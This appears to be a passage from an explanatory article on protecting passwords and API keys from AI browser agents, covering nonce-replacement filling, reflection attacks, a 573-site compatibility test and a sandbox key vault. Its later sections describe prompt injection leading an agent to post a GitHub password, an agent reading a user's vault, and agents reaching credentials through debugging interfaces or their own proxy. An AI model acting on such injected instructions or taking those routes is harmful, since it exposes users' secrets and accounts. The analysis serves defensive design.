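2. Ana submits the form. Firefox prepares a request with the body `username=ana&password=k7Qw2mXr9Tz4`.
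3. Bitwarden checks where the request is going and where the nonce appears in it.
4. If the request looks safe, Bitwarden gives Firefox the field's name, the nonce, the real password and the origin that may receive it.
5. Firefox makes its own checks and changes the body to `username=ana&password=Plum%26Tin%3D482`. It encodes the symbols as it would for any form.
6. Firefox encrypts the request and sends it to the supplier.

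Neither program puts the real password into the page, even if the supplier rejects the login and leaves the form on the screen.

The table shows which checks each program makes.

| Check | Bitwarden | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| The page is not inside a frame | Yes | No |
| The connection is secure | Yes | Only that the address has the right scheme |
| The destination matches the saved origin | Yes | Yes |
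| The nonce is not in the web address | Yes | No |
| The field has the same name as the one Bitwarden filled | Yes | Yes |
| The field contains the nonce and nothing else | No | Yes |

If Firefox's checks fail, it sends the request with the nonce still in it. The login fails, but the password stays secret.

Checking the origin and field name twice guards against a mistake in either program. For example, Browser Use's domain check once misread an unusual web address, and a second check by the browser would have caught the error. A drawback of the rule against frames is that it excludes login forms that a website embeds from another company.

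Gautam and colleagues also considered moving logins from web pages into the browser's own windows, and using protocols that don't send the password to the server. Moving logins would change how people sign in, and the protocols would require changes to websites too. Nonce replacement mostly needs a few browser makers to cooperate, which is much more realistic than changing millions of websites.

### Why the exchange comes after extensions have read the request

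Keeping the password out of the page doesn't hide it from browser extensions. With the user's permission, an extension can read the body of each request before the browser sends it. If Firefox inserted the password before extensions read the request, a malicious one could copy it.

Before sending a request, the browser notifies extensions in three stages: `onBeforeRequest`, `onBeforeSendHeaders` and `onSendHeaders`. Gautam and colleagues first placed their new stage, `onRequestCredentials`, before all three. That would have protected the password from scripts in the page, but extensions could have read it at the later stages, so they moved it after `onSendHeaders`, which they identify as the last existing stage where an extension can read the request body.

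The new stage needed protection too, because other extensions can ask Firefox to notify them when it begins. In the design, Firefox shows them the request body as it was before any replacement. The tested version doesn't show them the body at all, so Bitwarden has to inspect the request at `onBeforeRequest` and supply the password later.

| Moment | What scripts in the page can read | What other extensions can read | What Firefox has |
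|---|---|---|---|
| After filling | The nonce | The nonce | The nonce |
| While Firefox prepares the request | The nonce | The nonce, in the request body | The nonce |
| During the exchange | The nonce | No request body | The nonce and the password |
| When Firefox sends the request | The nonce | No request body | The request with the real password |

The researchers collected 101,414 extensions from Chrome's store in 2022 and found that 4,169 could read the body of any web request. Of these, 19 had at least 500,000 users each. Probably only a small share are malicious, but an attacker can also take over an honest developer's extension. In 2017, attackers stole logins through eight compromised extensions with more than 4.8 million users in total.

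The design would need some changes to work under Manifest V3, a newer set of rules for extensions, because the browser can no longer pause a request so that an extension can handle it. The password manager would have to give the browser the nonce, the password and the rules for using them in advance. Only the browser would then check each exchange, so a bug in the browser would be more serious.

### Reflection attacks

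A malicious script that can't read the password may still be able to get the website to display it. Gautam and colleagues call this a *reflection attack*. On the electricity supplier's website, it could work like this:

1. The script changes the login form so that it submits to the site's search page.
2. It renames the password field from `password` to `query`.
3. Ana submits the form. The request goes to the correct origin over a secure connection.
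4. If the browser replaces the nonce, the search page displays "No results for Plum&Tin=482", and the script reads the password there.

The check on the field's name keeps the search page from displaying the password. Bitwarden filled a field called `password`, but the request contains one called `query`, so Firefox leaves the nonce in place and the page displays "No results for k7Qw2mXr9Tz4". Origin binding doesn't help here, because the search page and the login page have the same origin.

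Stock and Johns had already described this attack, using a search page as their example, and had added the field-name check to prevent it. The 2024 paper by Gautam and colleagues is therefore wrong to say that Stock and Johns didn't consider an attacker who knew about the defence.

An attacker can get around the name check if some page on the site displays every field it receives. The script can then keep the field name `password` and change only the form's destination, sending it to that page. To prevent this, the password manager can save the exact address that receives logins, such as `https://supplier.example/login`, and release the password only to that address. The password manager's maker could supply these addresses for popular websites, or the software could record one the first time the user signs in. With recording, a malicious script already in the page at the first login could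 make the software save the wrong address.

Both checks would pass even if the login page repeated the password, for instance by filling in the form again after a failed attempt. An agent could then read the password without any attack, though a well-designed website shouldn't do this. Redaction like Playwright's would be a useful second defence here, because the software could search the text of the returned page for the password.

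A member of one browser team told Gautam and colleagues about an earlier effort that depended on websites to adopt it and had failed partly because it lacked a defence against reflection. The 2025 paper calls it the Digital Credentials API, but the description fits the Credential Management API, whose early version let the page rename the password field.

### Tests on 573 login pages

To test whether websites would still work, Gautam and colleagues searched the 1,000 most popular sites for login pages. After removing near-duplicates, such as Google's sites for different countries, they had 573. They submitted a login on each in both ordinary Firefox and their modified version, and recorded the outgoing requests through a proxy, a program that passes traffic between the browser and the internet.

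| Result | Login pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both browsers sent the same request | 554 | 96.7% |
| The page added a hash, which it calculated from the nonce | 11 | 1.9% |
| The page altered the password before sending it | 8 | 1.4% |

On the 11 pages that added a hash, the server would receive the real password alongside a hash of the nonce. The two would not match, so a server that compared them would reject the login. The other 8 pages encoded or hashed the nonce before sending it, so Firefox couldn't find it in the request and didn't insert the password.

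These results are encouraging, but the comparison covers only requests, not completed logins, so a website could still behave differently at a later step. The most popular sites also may not represent the millions of smaller ones, where older login code could be more common.

The researchers suggest that password managers keep a list of incompatible sites and fill in the real password on those sites, which would keep them working but remove the protection there. In the longer term, they propose running the page's own password-processing code in a locked-down part of the browser that can't send the password anywhere. They haven't built this, and it looks difficult because the software would have to identify that code on each website.

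The researchers ran the security tests on a login page they had built. They added scripts that tried to copy the password from the form and wrote extensions that tried to read it from the request. None succeeded. The testing also led them to the reflection attack, which would work if the password manager didn't check the destination. They were testing their own design, and an outside team might think of other attacks. Their code is public, so others can test it too.

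The exchange took 0.443 seconds on average, out of 4.522 seconds for the whole request. The paper gives this as 10.6%, but the figures work out to 9.8%. Replacing a few characters takes this long because Firefox has to discard the request body and build a new one. Users would probably tolerate the delay, since most people sign in only a few times a day and the researchers found no slowdown for requests without an exchange.

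They hoped to get the feature into Firefox and consulted Mozilla's developers while building it. Browser team members who replied to their questions were open to the idea but couldn't say when anyone would have time to work on it. Members of a password manager's team were also interested, because their customers worried about malicious extensions. At the time, the team advised blocking every extension except the password manager.

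### What an agent could still read

The researchers did not run an AI agent in the modified browser, so most of what follows is inferred from the design. The table compares the modified browser with one that fills in the real password and does not stop the agent from reading it.

| Where the agent looks | Ordinary filling | Nonce replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The password field, through a script | The password | The nonce |
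| A screenshot after someone clicks "show password" | The password | The nonce |
| The form after a rejected login | Possibly the password | Possibly the nonce, or the password if the server fills in the form again |
| A search page that repeats what the form sent | The password | The nonce, because of the field-name check |
| An account page that displays the saved password | The password | The password |
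| The browser's network tools for developers | The password | The password, in the tested version |

Nonce replacement could work without the pause that 1Password for Claude relies on, because a screenshot taken during the login would show at most the nonce. An agent might mistake the nonce for the real password and report it to the user, which would be confusing but wouldn't reveal the password.

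The design would also prevent an attack that Browser Use's address check does not stop, in which a hostile message on GitHub gets the agent to post the user's GitHub password in a public comment. If an agent in the modified Firefox copied the contents of the password box into a comment, it would publish only the nonce, because the comment field has a different name.

Bitwarden would normally find no saved login to fill on a phishing page. If an attacker changed a genuine form to submit to another website, that website would receive the nonce.

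The biggest uncertainty is the browser's debugging interface. Gautam and colleagues left the real password visible to `chrome.devtools.network`, which lets developer tools inspect requests, so that developers could find out why an exchange had failed. They note that the browser could show the nonce there instead. Their choice makes sense for a person fixing a website, but it could let an agent with similar access read the password. Browser Use's agent controls Chrome through Chrome's debugging interface, and Playwright offers the model details of network requests. A browser built for agents should hide the password from all such tools.

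An agent could also try to read the traffic after it leaves the browser. The researchers' test setup recorded request bodies this way, through a proxy. An agent that can run commands might be able to start its own proxy and get the browser to use and trust it. The design offers no protection at that point, because the request has to contain the real password. Running the agent and the browser on separate computers would make this harder, as long as the agent couldn't change the browser's network settings.

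A compromised browser or operating system could read the password during the exchange. The design also doesn't protect the password manager's own windows. In the Comet attack, the agent read passwords in the user's open vault. An agent that could open Bitwarden's vault could do the same without using a login form.

Incompatible websites are a bigger problem for agents than for people. If the password manager falls back to filling in the real password, the agent may be able to read it, so the software should pause the agent or ask the user to take over. The researchers point out that an attacker could also cause a failure on purpose, with a malicious script that breaks the login page when it detects what looks like a nonce, to get the user to type the real password. A user working through an agent might paste the password into the chat instead.

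The same technique could make the clipboard safer. Gautam and colleagues suggest that a password manager could copy a nonce instead of the password, then watch for someone to paste it into a browser tab. An agent that pasted it into a text editor would see only the nonce. They haven't built this feature, and it would work only in the browser at first. For other desktop programs, the operating system would have to swap the nonce for the password.

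### Security keys and API keys

The researchers also adapted the design to FIDO2, a standard for signing in with a security key or another device instead of a password. The website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with a private key that never leaves the device. A malicious script or extension can't steal that key, but it can alter the messages so that the user approves the attacker's login or the website registers the attacker's device. In the modified version, the website puts the real message in a part of its response that Firefox removes before scripts or extensions can read it. The page handles dummy values, and Firefox puts the device's real answer into the outgoing request. This blocked the attacks the team tested, all of which had worked without it. Each website would have to change two or three lines of server code, so adoption would probably be slower than for password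 replacement.

API keys don't have to pass through a web page, so they are easier than passwords to keep from an agent. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe a vault that adds the key to a request outside the agent's process. They work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault.

The agent writes and runs code in a sandbox. To use GitHub, the code names a *connector*, a saved configuration that includes GitHub's address and the user's key. The code then sends an ordinary request without a key. Outside the sandbox, the vault checks that the request is going to the connector's address and adds the key. The code doesn't need a nonce, because the vault is already set up to put the key in the right part of the request.

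This arrangement also avoids the session cookie that a website login leaves in the browser. The vault adds the API key to each request, so the agent can keep using the service without receiving anything equivalent to the key.

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested the vault in two experiments, one with a GitHub connector and one with a connector for FRED, an economic data service. They made 16 checks, which they call probes, and all 16 had the expected security result. The main ones were:

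| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the key work where it should? | The code requested the user's GitHub identity | GitHub accepted the request |
| Can the code see the key in its own request? | It inspected a request it had prepared for GitHub | No key |
| Has the vault left the key in the sandbox? | It searched 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations | No key found |
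| Does the vault send the key to other websites? | It contacted three services that repeat the requests they receive, and OpenAI's API | No key in the repeated requests; OpenAI refused access |
| Can the code use the cloud server's own identity? | It contacted the addresses where Amazon and Google servers provide temporary credentials | No answer within six seconds |

The successful GitHub request matters because a sandbox with no keys at all would pass most of the other tests. The FRED request failed because the connector was set up to put the key in a request header, but FRED requires it in the web address. The researchers report this failure separately from the 16 probes. FRED's reply shows that the network was working, but not that the vault had added a key, so the GitHub experiment is much better evidence that the vault keeps a working key from the agent.

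Even so, the test was small and run by the product's own developers. They searched for keys in recognizable formats and could have missed one that looked different. They also didn't test redirects, attacks on a service that is supposed to receive the key, or tools that operate a browser. The services that repeated requests were all at other addresses, where the vault shouldn't send the key anyway. None of the probes covered a reflection attack, which would use a page at the correct address that repeats the key.

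The vault also does little to limit what an agent can do with a key it can't read. Kenney and colleagues scored several risks by likelihood and impact, with a maximum of 25. They estimate that the vault lowers the score for pasting a secret into a prompt from 25 to 4, but lowers the score for a connector with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. If the GitHub key allows deletion, a hijacked agent can name the connector and delete the user's code.
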